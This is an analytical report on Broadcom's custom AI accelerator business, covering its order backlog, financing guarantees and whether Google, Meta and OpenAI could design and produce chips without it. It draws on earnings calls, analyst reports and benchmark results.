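### How much of this is binding

Even the $345 billion is a forecast. The firmest number available is about $164.6 billion, which Broadcom gave in its report for May as its remaining obligations under multi-year contracts with firm customer commitments. This includes a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators that Broadcom signed that quarter. Broadcom doesn't name the customer in the report, but the timing fits Google's new agreement, which runs to 2031.

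Broadcom's reported and forecast AI revenue from May 2026 to the end of fiscal 2028 totals about $383 billion. The $164.6 billion in firm commitments equals at most 43% of that. The true share is lower because the commitments also cover software contracts and may include deliveries after 2028.

The remaining orders still have value. The $164.6 billion excludes contracts with an original term of a year or less and contracts that customers can cancel at will. Broadcom sells a great deal under such terms. It expected to collect about 30% of the firm amount, or $49 billion, over the following 12 months, but its revenue in the next two quarters alone should be about $64 billion. Broadcom also reported that customers who can cancel generally don't. But that record covers all kinds of customers, including buyers of office software, and Broadcom has little experience with customers that order several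 gigawatts at a time.

The firm figures also show how much Broadcom depends on its customers. Broadcom has to buy $128.1 billion of supplies, mostly for chips, while its customers have firmly committed to at most $164.6 billion of chips and software combined. If an AI company postponed a large order that it was free to postpone, Broadcom would still have to pay for many of the parts. It could use some of them, such as memory, in other customers' chips, but nobody else could use a half-finished processor made for OpenAI.

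Broadcom's five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue in the first half of fiscal 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, and the company expects to stay dependent on a few customers. It warns shareholders in its report that losing any one of the five, or a significant fall in that customer's demand, could materially harm the business. It also warns that large customers sometimes delay orders, and that AI products are especially prone to such swings because sales follow the customers' building schedules and product launches. These are standard warnings that companies publish partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. They are still useful to weigh against Tan's tone on the calls, because a customer with several gigawatts on order has a lot of bargaining power over a supplier that has already bought the parts.

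### Who pays for the chips

Broadcom has also started to help some customers arrange financing. In June, Apollo (2026), a large American investment firm, announced a financing platform with Broadcom and the investment company Blackstone. The partners intend it to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, using Broadcom's XPUs and networking. The first deal raised $35 billion to equip a little over one gigawatt for Anthropic.

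Under the arrangement described in Broadcom's filing, an investor takes over the agreements to buy racks of AI chips and leases the computing capacity to the customer, which pays over five years. Broadcom guarantees these payments. Its exposure grows as the racks go into service, shrinks as the customer pays, and can reach $29 billion. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks to reduce its loss.

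This is a large promise, even for Broadcom, which had $24 billion in cash at the beginning of August. Amie Thuener, its chief financial officer, told analysts that Broadcom might provide "modest" guarantees in future deals and regarded them as low risk. She said it would decide case by case whether to take on similar exposure for each further gigawatt. Broadcom could hardly repeat the first deal every time, as its free cash flow in the third quarter was a record $13.7 billion. If all 20 gigawatts needed $35 billion each, investors would have to provide $700 billion, and guarantees on the same scale would expose Broadcom to as much as $580 billion.

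The first deal comes to close to $35 billion for each gigawatt of equipment, which is easier to reconcile with Tan's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion for Broadcom's share than with $11.5 billion.

Tan said only Anthropic and OpenAI need this help, and that the other four customers can pay for the chips themselves. He thinks a lab can earn $30 billion a year from each gigawatt, which would soon cover the cost of the chips. That may be right, but it depends on demand for AI services keeping up with a tenfold increase in Anthropic's yearly deployments between 2026 and 2028. About three-quarters of the gigawatts planned for 2028 are for these two companies, which can't yet pay for them out of their own cash flow. Tan pointed out that Anthropic's position could improve if it goes public.

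Vivek Arya, who had raised customer-owned tooling in December, asked on the September call how much control the labs have over their choice of chip. They often rely on cloud companies for buildings and power, and sometimes on firms connected to Nvidia. Tan acknowledged that the labs use other companies' data centres for now, but said they were becoming hyperscalers and would run their own.

Arya raised this to question whether Broadcom's orders were secure, but it also affects what the orders prove about engineering. A lab might choose Broadcom because Broadcom will guarantee its lease, in which case the order is stronger evidence about the lab's credit than about its chip designers. A lab that switched to COT would have to pay for wafers and memory long before its chips earned anything, and persuade lenders to back an untested chip without Broadcom's guarantee. For Anthropic and OpenAI,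 financing may be as big an obstacle as the SerDes or the packaging, but it is hardly an obstacle for Google or Meta.

### Would the orders look different if customers could manage alone?

The orders probably won't show before 2029 whether a customer can replace Broadcom. Suppose one of the six customers had started a COT programme on the day Tan spoke in March 2026. At the pace described earlier, its first large shipments would come between late 2028 and early 2030. Until then, it would keep ordering from Broadcom, and it might order more than before in case its own chip came late. Its orders through 2028 would therefore look much the same whether it could not replace Broadcom or was already halfway to doing so.

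Large orders from a supplier are weak evidence that the buyer can't develop chips itself. Google buys billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's GPUs, but that doesn't show that Google can't develop an accelerator.

The development work for later years is better evidence for Tan, because it reflects choices customers are making now. He said in September that OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out and that Broadcom and OpenAI were already developing a third. Broadcom is also working with Google on the TPUs it expects to sell in 2028 and 2029, and it plans to deliver three generations of Meta's accelerator by the end of 2027. A customer that expected to do all the work itself soon would have less reason to begin another generation with a partner, though it might do so as insurance.

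This supports the business reading of Tan's claim, that COT will not take meaningful business from Broadcom for years, but only up to about 2028 and perhaps 2029. That is shorter than "many years" suggests, and the evidence for the later part is mostly plans. The orders also don't show Broadcom's share of each customer's purchases. If a customer bought 2 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom one year, and 10 gigawatts the next with 6 of them from Broadcom, Tan could report that the order had tripled even though the customer bought two-fifths of its chips elsewhere.

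The orders only indirectly support the production reading, that AI companies cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner. They suggest that wafers, memory and substrates are scarce enough that a newcomer would struggle to get them at short notice, which would slow down even a company with an excellent design. But a shortage can end, and a rich customer can reserve supplies itself. Finding out whether an AI company could do the engineering requires looking at how the chip programmes divide the work.

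## Why does Google still use Broadcom after a decade of TPUs?

Google has had more time than any other AI company to learn to work without a design partner. It put its first TPU into production in 2016, and Tom's Hardware calls the programme the most mature of its kind among the hyperscalers. Yet Broadcom has worked on every generation, and Google signed a new long-term agreement with it in April 2026. Google has also started giving some of the work to MediaTek, so it is less dependent on Broadcom than one might infer from the agreement.

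### Who does what on a TPU

*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) traces the project to 2013, when Google realized that it would have to double its number of data centres to use AI widely. According to SemiAnalysis' *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy*, Google did most of the design of the first six chips, up to TPU v5. Broadcom helped with the middle and later stages, more on some chips than on others. TSMC manufactured all six, and Samsung and SK Hynix supplied the HBM from the second generation on.

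One of Broadcom's main contributions was its SerDes, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. TPUs depend heavily on these circuits because of how Google connects its chips. Each Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, exchanges data directly with six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. A rack holds 64 chips, and optical switches can join 144 racks into one machine of 9,216. Google has linked TPUs across racks since 2017, as Patel and colleagues note, so it hardly needs Broadcom's help to design a cluster, but the grid works only if every chip has fast, reliable links.

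Sources disagree about whether MediaTek helped develop Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. In March 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that MediaTek would work on the next TPU, due for production in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly partnering with MediaTek for next-generation TPU production* (2025) added that MediaTek would handle the input and output modules. TrendForce's *Google Reportedly Teams Up with MediaTek for 7th-Gen TPU* (2025) identified this chip as the seventh generation, and Peddie and Tom's Hardware later listed MediaTek among Ironwood's developers. These sources probably confused Ironwood with the eighth generation, since Google announced Ironwood only a month after The Information's report and the 2026 production date fits the eighth generation better.

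### The eighth generation and after

On 22 April 2026, Google announced two versions of the TPU at once for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*. The 8t is for training models and the 8i is for running them.

Before the launch, Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* and The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia* both assigned the training chip, the 8t, to Broadcom and the 8i to MediaTek. In September, Hock Tan said the reverse, that Broadcom makes the 8i and MediaTek the 8t. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the same words, so this isn't one of the transcript's errors. Tan knows which chip his company ships, and The Next Web also expected the eighth generation in late 2027, more than a year after Broadcom began delivering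 it.

Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) also assigned the 8t to MediaTek and described a new division of labour. Google designs the compute die, which does the arithmetic, and buys the HBM itself. MediaTek provides a separate die for input and output. In its full service, Broadcom buys the memory and adds 15% to 20% to the price, so buying it directly would save Google $1.5 billion to $2 billion on every $10 billion of memory.

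If this is right, Google has taken over much of what Broadcom used to do, but it still gets outside help with the input and output die, which contains the SerDes. That is the part AI companies have least experience with. It is less clear whether Google "designing" the compute die includes the physical layout or stops at the logic.

Counterpoint Research expects MediaTek to also work on the 8t's successor, codenamed Humufish. Mass production would start in late 2027 at the earliest, and the chip may depend on an Intel packaging process whose yield is still unproven. The evidence for later chips is much weaker. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* gives MediaTek sole charge of a ninth-generation chip, but the same article gets the eighth generation backwards. For the tenth, tbreak quotes a SemiAnalysis note that mentions "market chatter" about AMD. Neither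 Google nor AMD has said more about it, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU戰線展開 聯發科、超微、博通或許「並不互斥」* (2026).

| TPU | Design partner | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First six generations | Broadcom | Good: press and analyst accounts agree |
| Ironwood (seventh) | Broadcom | Firm for Broadcom; MediaTek's part is doubtful |
| 8i | Broadcom | Firm: Tan told investors so |
| 8t | MediaTek | Fairly firm: Tan and Counterpoint Research agree |
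| Humufish | MediaTek | Moderate: analysts' forecast |
| Triggerfish (ninth) | MediaTek | Weak: press report |
| Tenth generation | Several, perhaps including AMD | Rumour |

### The reported plan to leave by 2027

In September 2023, The Information reported, citing one unnamed person, that Google executives had extensively discussed dropping Broadcom as early as 2027 and designing the TPU entirely in-house. According to the report, the two companies had spent months in a standoff over Broadcom's prices, and Google could have saved billions of dollars a year by leaving. The report also said Google had been working since 2022 to replace Broadcom with Marvell as the supplier of a networking chip.

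Broadcom's shares fell by as much as 4.3% that day, according to Reuters' *Google expects no change in its relationship with AI chip supplier Broadcom* (2023). SiliconANGLE's *Google reaffirms Broadcom chip partnership* (2023) reported that Google called Broadcom "an excellent partner" and said it saw no change in the relationship. In Bloomberg's *Broadcom Falls on Report of Google Weighing AI Chip Replacement* (2023), a Google spokesperson said the company was working with Broadcom "and multiple other suppliers for the long term", but neither statement denied that executives had discussed leaving Broadcom.

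Google clearly isn't about to drop Broadcom, since it signed a new long-term agreement with it in April 2026. Nothing public shows that Google made a serious attempt to replace Broadcom. A leak about leaving is useful to a customer in a price dispute, whether or not the customer means to leave. Google has since done part of what the report described, if it now designs the 8t's compute die. If the report's source was right, Google's executives thought that about four years would be enough to take over the rest of the design work.

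### What Google agreed to in April 2026

Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a securities filing on 6 April 2026, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, it will provide networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031".

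As the filing is worded, the 2031 date applies to the components, and the TPU agreement has no stated end. The filing's phrase "up to" suggests that the supply of components could end earlier. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applied the date to both the chips and the components, and most people now describe the deal that way. The companies disclosed no financial terms.

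In June, Tan conceded that Google would also use other sources when asked whether it had committed to a fixed amount of money or to a share of its orders. He said Google had made a very large dollar commitment, according to Dolphin Research's *AVGO (Trans)* (2026), a condensed account of the call. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reported that Macquarie, an investment bank, took his answer as an admission that Broadcom was losing part of the TPU business.

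Google's needs are growing fast. A dollar commitment secures Broadcom a large business for years, but as far as Tan has described it, the commitment doesn't stop Google from giving most of that growth to someone else.

### Can't leave, or doesn't need to?

One explanation is that Google can't replace Broadcom. If so, we would expect Google to leave its most demanding chips with Broadcom, give other suppliers only minor work, take projects back from them when they go badly, and have to accept Broadcom's prices. The other explanation is that Google doesn't need to replace Broadcom because a second supplier gives it enough bargaining power. Then we would expect Google to give that supplier a chip Google really needs, avoid promising Broadcom a fixed share, and stay with Broadcom on better terms.

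Google's choices since 2025 fit the second explanation better. The 8t, its training chip, is a substantial project. Counterpoint Research forecasts that shipments of the 8t and its successor will grow from about 400,000 in 2026 to nearly 5 million in 2028. MediaTek would then account for 26% of all custom AI server chips, second to Broadcom. *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek's own target is 15% to 20% of the market in 2027. These are forecasts, but even a third of the 2028 volume would be enough to worry Broadcom.

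A buyer can use a rival supplier to negotiate a lower price before the rival has delivered anything. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs, before it had installed any. It is hard to tell whether Google has got a similar discount from Broadcom. Broadcom's overall margin has been falling, but the company attributes this to selling more accelerators, and more memory with them, and it doesn't report the margin on TPUs separately.

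The first explanation does have some support, though. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis considers MediaTek clearly inferior to Broadcom in networking, and said that Google had to divert engineers to make the relationship work. Tan's boast that the 8i shipped before the 8t despite a later start also fits this explanation, but the 8t wasn't necessarily late, since Counterpoint Research had expected production to begin in late 2026. If it was late, Google could be partly to blame, because it reportedly designed the main die. A delay caused by Google would support Tan's view of customers who do their own design work more than his view of MediaTek.

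Delay is also very expensive for Google. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said that servers with Google's own chips pay for themselves in less than a year (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). At that rate, a server earns back at least 8% of its cost every month. The Next Web put the saving from MediaTek's chip at 20% to 30%. Even if Google saved 25% on the whole server, a three-month delay would postpone about the same amount in earnings. It can therefore make sense for Google to pay Broadcom's margin on one chip to get it sooner, even if its own engineers could eventually do the work.

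Google may also need more engineers than any one partner can spare. It added MediaTek as a second partner for the generation in which it first launched two chips, and it now wants to sell TPUs to other companies as well as use them. If so, MediaTek's work adds to Broadcom's more than it replaces it. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing list of partners, which would fit either adding to Broadcom's work or replacing it.

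Google could probably replace Broadcom over a few years, but has chosen to make it compete instead. The replacement would be MediaTek or another partner, so Google's bargaining power depends on whether MediaTek can finish a TPU, not on whether Google can do so alone. The input and output die is the part to watch, because if Google designs it in the ninth or tenth generation, or licenses the SerDes and does the rest, it will have very little left to hand over to a partner.

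### What Google's record means for the three readings

The design reading, that AI companies cannot design competitive chips, fits Google's record poorly. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran an open-weight language model on Google's Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. At its best setting, Ironwood processed 50% more text per dollar than the B200. But Nvidia's chips did better with a compact number format that Ironwood doesn't support directly, and Nvidia's larger GB300 system, running more fully optimized software, was about 30% better value in the middle of the range.

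These results also weaken Tan's argument that a developer needs a chip that can match Nvidia's. Ironwood became generally available about a year after Nvidia's Blackwell chips and has roughly 10% less peak speed than the GB200. But Google's total cost per chip is about 44% lower than for a GB200 server, according to Patel and colleagues, even after it pays Broadcom what they call a hefty margin. Broadcom contributed to Ironwood, so Google is only partly responsible for its results. Good results from the 8t would be stronger evidence against Tan's claim, because Broadcom did not design it.

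Google's record is consistent with the production reading of Tan's claim, that AI companies cannot mass-produce chips without a design partner. In ten years Google has never mass-produced a TPU without one. This is some evidence for the claim, because Google has had the money, the experience and a reason to try. It is weaker evidence than a failed attempt would be, since Google could always get a partner's help at a price that left the TPU much cheaper than Nvidia's chips. If the 8t reaches the volumes analysts expect, Google's record will also show that the partner needn't be Broadcom.

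Tan is right about Google so far on the business reading of his claim, that COT will not take meaningful business from Broadcom for years. But that is partly because his forecast covers only COT, and the orders Broadcom is losing go to MediaTek, which isn't COT. If Google now designs its own compute die and buys its own memory, some of the work has still moved to the customer, which is what worried investors when they asked about COT. Google could keep taking over one piece at a time for years without making Tan's forecast strictly false.

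## How independent is Meta's chip programme?

Meta has been giving Broadcom more work, unlike Google, which has been taking work away. In April 2026, Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom to several more generations of MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. It did so after buying a chip company in 2025 whose engineers could, in principle, have replaced a design partner.

### What MTIA does

MTIA stands for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, where inference means running a finished model. Meta introduced the first version in 2023 and has mostly used the chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements to show people. Meta (2026) said in March that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of them for this kind of work.

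Recommendation models strain a chip differently from language models. More than 99% of their parameters can sit in lookup tables spread over hundreds of accelerators, so the chips constantly have to exchange data. On a GPU, this traffic competes with the arithmetic for the same cores, and both slow down. *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes how Meta added 16 engines dedicated to this traffic and put the network connections inside the chip's package. Heavy arithmetic then loses less than 0.5% of its speed while the chips communicate. Meta made this measurement itself, but the design is a good example of what an AI company can contribute, because Meta knows better than any supplier what slows its models down.

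Meta is shifting its newer chips towards generative AI. The table follows the roadmap in Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years*, published on 11 March 2026.

| Chip | Main use | Main change | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 100 and 200 | Running recommendation models | First two generations | Hundreds of thousands in use |
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | Built-in networking | In production |
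| MTIA 400 | Generative AI and recommendation | Two compute dies, 51% more memory bandwidth | Lab tests complete |
| MTIA 450 | Running generative models | Twice the memory bandwidth of the 400 | Mass deployment due in early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Running generative models | 50% more memory bandwidth than the 450 | Mass deployment due in 2027 |

Meta wants to release a new chip about every six months. Since a chip often takes two years to reach production, Meta needs about four in development at once. It makes this easier by building each chip from several dies that it can upgrade separately, and by using the same racks for the last three generations. Even so, a team working under COT would have to handle several tape-outs and production launches in quick succession, which is a good reason to keep a partner with spare engineers.

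### Where Broadcom comes in

Meta calls the chips "homegrown" and, in the same sentence, credits a "close partnership with Broadcom". Its engineers shape the architecture and write the software. Under the April agreement, Broadcom also helps design the new chips, which build on its XPU platform. Broadcom said they would be the AI industry's first custom chips made on a two-nanometre process, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Meta seems to depend on Broadcom for more of the work than Google does, since Google reportedly designs the main die of its 8t chip and buys the memory itself.

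Meta's payments to Broadcom were still modest in 2025. Meta told shareholders that it paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion that year for engineering services and components, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta paid $15.6 billion to Broadcom last year* (2026). (The $15.6 billion in the title appears to be the same sum in yuan.) At the $11.5 billion per gigawatt that Broadcom's 2027 outlook implies, $2.3 billion would buy only a fifth of a gigawatt of chips.

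Tan had also been on Meta's board for two years when the two companies signed the April agreement. According to Meta, he then gave up the seat and became an adviser on its custom chips. His advice may be good, but he is unlikely to recommend COT.

### Was the roadmap "alive and well"?

The doubts about MTIA began on 17 February 2026, when Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) described the deal as a sign that Meta's new training chip, planned for wide use that year, might be late. It also cited a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, of "technical challenges" with the chips.

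Ten days later, Çıtak (2026) reported more specifically, in *Meta scraps advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks*, that Meta had abandoned its most advanced training chip. The story came from The Information, which gave the chip's codename as Olympus, according to Tech Brew (2026). KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, added that Meta had earlier dropped a version of another training chip, Iris.

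The Nvidia purchase was weak evidence of trouble, since Meta would need many GPUs even if its own chips were on time. The Olympus story was stronger evidence because it concerned a particular chip. By early March, some analysts feared MTIA as a whole had stalled, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026).

Tan answered the rumours on the March earnings call. He said that, "contrary to recent analyst reports", Meta's MTIA roadmap was "alive and well" and Broadcom was "shipping now". MarketBeat noted that Broadcom had never before named Meta on an earnings call as a buyer of its custom chips, so Tan must have thought the rumours worth stopping. He was also on Meta's board, so he was well placed to know whether they were true.

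Tan and The Information could both be right, because a company can cancel one chip and continue with the rest. Meta's roadmap, published a week after the call, fits both accounts. It listed MTIA 300 as in production, which supports Tan. But none of the chips on it was mainly for training language models, and Sherwood News saw a shift away from training. In July, *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, also reported that Meta had cancelled Olympus, its most ambitious chip. Tan had refuted the claim that MTIA was dying, but not the report of that cancellation.

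In June, Tan said that Broadcom had received Meta's first order under the April agreement, for one gigawatt, and would begin delivering it in the second half of 2027, according to MarketBeat. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that another MTIA chip would enter production much sooner. This matches Tan's forecast to investors in September that production shipments of MTIA would take place in Broadcom's fourth quarter. Broadcom has not yet reported results for that quarter.

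Meta still planned to deploy its next chips, codenamed Arke and Astrid, in 2027, according to The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). These are probably MTIA 450 and 500. If so, Meta had kept to the dates it gave in March for six months, a better record than the February headlines suggested.

### The Rivos purchase

Meta may already have bought a way to leave Broadcom. According to Ma and colleagues, it spent more than $2.5 billion in 2025 on Rivos, a chip start-up, and gained the ability to manage the manufacture and testing of its chips under COT. They call the purchase a poor bargain, since Meta could have built a COT team from scratch for perhaps $100 million a year. At that rate, $2.5 billion would have funded the team for 25 years. But a new team would have needed years to become reliable, and Meta may have been paying to save time.

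If so, Meta has wasted much of what it bought. Olympus was supposed to use Rivos' processor design, which resembles a GPU and is easier to program than MTIA. Meta cancelled it because the package and the wider system were too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Managers then divided the Rivos engineers among existing teams. Meta laid off about 30% of those who had joined, and others left after receiving their first shares in May. Meta now plans to keep its existing architecture through a future MTIA 600. A new project called Phoebe would use Rivos' technology, but its tape-out isn't due until 2028, and some people inside Meta think it could eventually be cancelled too.

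This account relies partly on former employees, who may have grievances, and Ma and colleagues wrote it to criticise Meta's management. But if the main facts are right, they help explain why COT takes so long. A company can hire people who know how to bring a chip to production, but much of their value comes from having worked together, and Meta broke up the team. This makes Tan's phrase "many years" look more reasonable, although he was talking about technology rather than management.

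### Buying from everyone else

Meta's other large orders are for finished chips. A week after the Nvidia deal, AMD (2026) announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting in the second half of 2026. The purchases will run over five years, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, valued them at "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026).

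The AMD order is for up to 6 gigawatts over five years, an average of at most 1.2 gigawatts a year. Broadcom expects to deliver 3 gigawatts of MTIA chips by the end of 2028. Most of them should arrive in the 18 months from mid-2027, at about 2 gigawatts a year. If both plans hold, Meta will be installing its own chips faster than AMD's during that period.

The AMD deal also falls between buying a standard chip and designing one, because the first gigawatt uses a version of AMD's MI450 made for Meta. Ma and colleagues report that it has half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks of the standard chip. Meta's recommendation teams wanted more ordinary processors for each GPU, but its language-model researchers have no interest in the resulting chip. Meta can therefore get a customized chip without designing it, but it can still choose a version that doesn't suit its needs.

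Whether Meta will buy Google's TPUs is much less certain. The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was considering them, and SiliconANGLE found no announced deal in February 2026. Rallies' *Meta scraps second-generation Olympus AI accelerator, boosts Nvidia and AMD supply deals* reports that Meta plans to deploy TPUs, but the summary also wrongly treats the loss of Olympus as the end of Meta's custom chips.

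Meta is also trying other partners for custom chips, though not all of these projects are accelerators. The Next Web (2026) lists processors designed with Arm among Meta's commitments. Liu (2026), in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google*, cites industry sources who expect Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain key partners and count MediaTek as another. Farooqui (2026), in *Meta reportedly ends custom chip development work with Samsung*, cites Korean media reports that Samsung had suspended work on a custom chip at Meta's request.

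Such changes make it harder for Meta to reduce its dependence on Broadcom. Ma and colleagues write that some suppliers now give priority to Amazon's or Google's designs because Meta so often cancels its own. Under COT, Meta would have to win over those suppliers itself.

### Has MTIA got off the ground?

In an August 2026 SemiAnalysis article on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, Shan and colleagues wrote that Meta's and Microsoft's accelerator programmes had not succeeded, although both companies had been working on chips much longer than OpenAI. They mentioned this in passing to support their argument that avoiding Nvidia's margin isn't enough to make a custom chip succeed.

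Taken literally, Tan's claim is wrong about Meta. Meta has made hundreds of thousands of working chips, several times the 100,000 that Tan set as his test of production, even if it needed Broadcom's help. It was also already using MTIA 300 to train recommendation models when the article appeared.

The verdict is much fairer if it refers to chips for large language models, the subject of the article. Meta's *Introducing Our Next Generation Infrastructure for AI* (2024) already mentioned work on extending MTIA to generative AI. Two years later, Meta had tested its chips with language models but had not yet mass-deployed the generations it built for them. Meta describes MTIA 400's raw performance as competitive with leading commercial products, but raw performance is a poor guide to how fast a chip runs real models.

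MTIA will also remain a small part of Meta's computing for some time. The News International reported that Meta wants 14 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. Even if the first gigawatt from the April agreement arrived by the end of that year, it would be only 7% of the total.

### Does Meta's experience support Tan?

Meta's record mostly shows that custom chips are hard to make even with a partner. Broadcom worked with both Meta and OpenAI, yet SemiAnalysis considers OpenAI's first chip a triumph and Meta's programme a disappointment. Broadcom's help can't explain that difference, so the customer's own decisions probably matter more, including how ambitious the design is, whether the software is ready and whether managers stick to a plan.

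Olympus would be better evidence for Tan if Meta had intended to produce it under COT, because it would then be the nearest thing to a hyperscaler trying and failing to do without a partner. Rivos' skills make such a plan plausible, but it isn't clear who would have handled production. The reported reasons for the cancellation are also mixed, since Broadcom might have helped with an overambitious package but could hardly have finished Meta's software.

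Meta's experience supports Tan's prediction that COT will not take meaningful business from Broadcom for years. Meta had the money and had bought a team with the relevant skills, but it still chose Broadcom for several more generations. Phoebe will be a better test of whether Meta can do the work alone. If Meta brings the chip to volume production without a partner, probably in 2029 or 2030, the Rivos purchase will have given it a real alternative to Broadcom. If it hands Phoebe to Broadcom after spending $2.5 billion to be able to work without it, Meta will be a much stronger example for Tan than it is now.

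## What does OpenAI's first chip say about the claim?

OpenAI had far less experience with chips than Google or Meta when it began working with Broadcom. Yet its first accelerator, Jalapeño, beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that Shan and colleagues had been able to test on several leading open models. This is strong evidence that AI companies can design competitive chips, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without a partner, since OpenAI worked with Broadcom.

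### Who did what

OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own accelerators. OpenAI aims to have them all running by 2029, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. The two companies unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. Two months later, OpenAI presented its architecture and first test results at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. The chip is for inference, not training new models.

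OpenAI (2026) described the division of labour when it unveiled the chip. OpenAI designed the architecture around its knowledge of its own models and how it serves them to users. Broadcom did the "silicon implementation", which roughly means turning the design into something a foundry can make, and supplied the networking. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Nusca (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Broadcom’s AI chip has a name* that TSMC makes the chips.

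The division of work between OpenAI and Broadcom is less clear than this list suggests. The same announcement calls the chip "co-developed", and Axios reported that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed its knowledge of "connectivity and other areas". Those other areas could be minor or include much of the detailed logic.

Hock Tan used the occasion to argue that a company needs its own chips to lead in AI. "You cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU," he told Axios. Combined with his remarks in March, this argument leaves an AI company little choice but to hire a firm like Broadcom.

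### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI says that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI counts from the start of design. That would have been in February 2025, after roughly seven months of recruiting engineers and deciding what to build.

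*Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, includes a third figure, 19 months. In the introduction, Lorica writes that AI helped to compress "parts of the development cycle" to nine months, a narrower claim than the one in OpenAI's announcement.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI hires the first engineers and starts design work |
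| About February 2025 | OpenAI's nine months begin (counting back from tape-out) |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and Broadcom announce the 10-gigawatt agreement |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing finished chips |
| June 2026 | Unveiling |
| August 2026 | Test results and Hot Chips presentation |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment |
| End of 2027 | Most of the first year's large-scale output due |

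The 16-month figure is the fairer one to compare with the 18 to 24 months that analysts consider fast, because that range starts from the concept. By that measure, OpenAI was two to eight months faster, which is remarkable for a new team but a smaller lead than "nine months" suggests. Tape-out also came less than halfway through the project. If production goes to plan, OpenAI will have taken about three and a half years to get from its first hires to producing chips in large volumes.

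OpenAI gives its own AI models some of the credit for the speed. Futurum gives much of it to Broadcom, arguing that a new design can reach tape-out this quickly only if the packaging and networking already exist, and that without them it would probably take closer to the usual time. The packaging half of this argument looks doubtful, because Futurum had in mind Broadcom's method of stacking processor dies, while Jalapeño, as OpenAI later described it, has a single large processor die. The networking half is stronger, since every rack depends on Broadcom's switches. Broadcom must also have started its share of the design well before OpenAI announced their agreement, because the announcement came only a month before tape-out.

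### How the tests worked

OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis. A system that runs AI models can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, and it usually does more work per watt when it serves many. InferenceX therefore measures each system at a range of speeds instead of giving it a single score.

The engineers ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and two larger Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. Each request contained about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each answer about 1,000. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). Each pair lists Jalapeño's figure first, then Nvidia's. The GB200 and GB300 are both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

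| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Seconds to complete a request | Top speed for one user (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 / 1.80 | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 / 5.99 | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 / 5.31 | 694 / 182 |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt and completed requests faster. In June, Tan had rated it only equal to Blackwell and Google's TPUs, according to Nusca.

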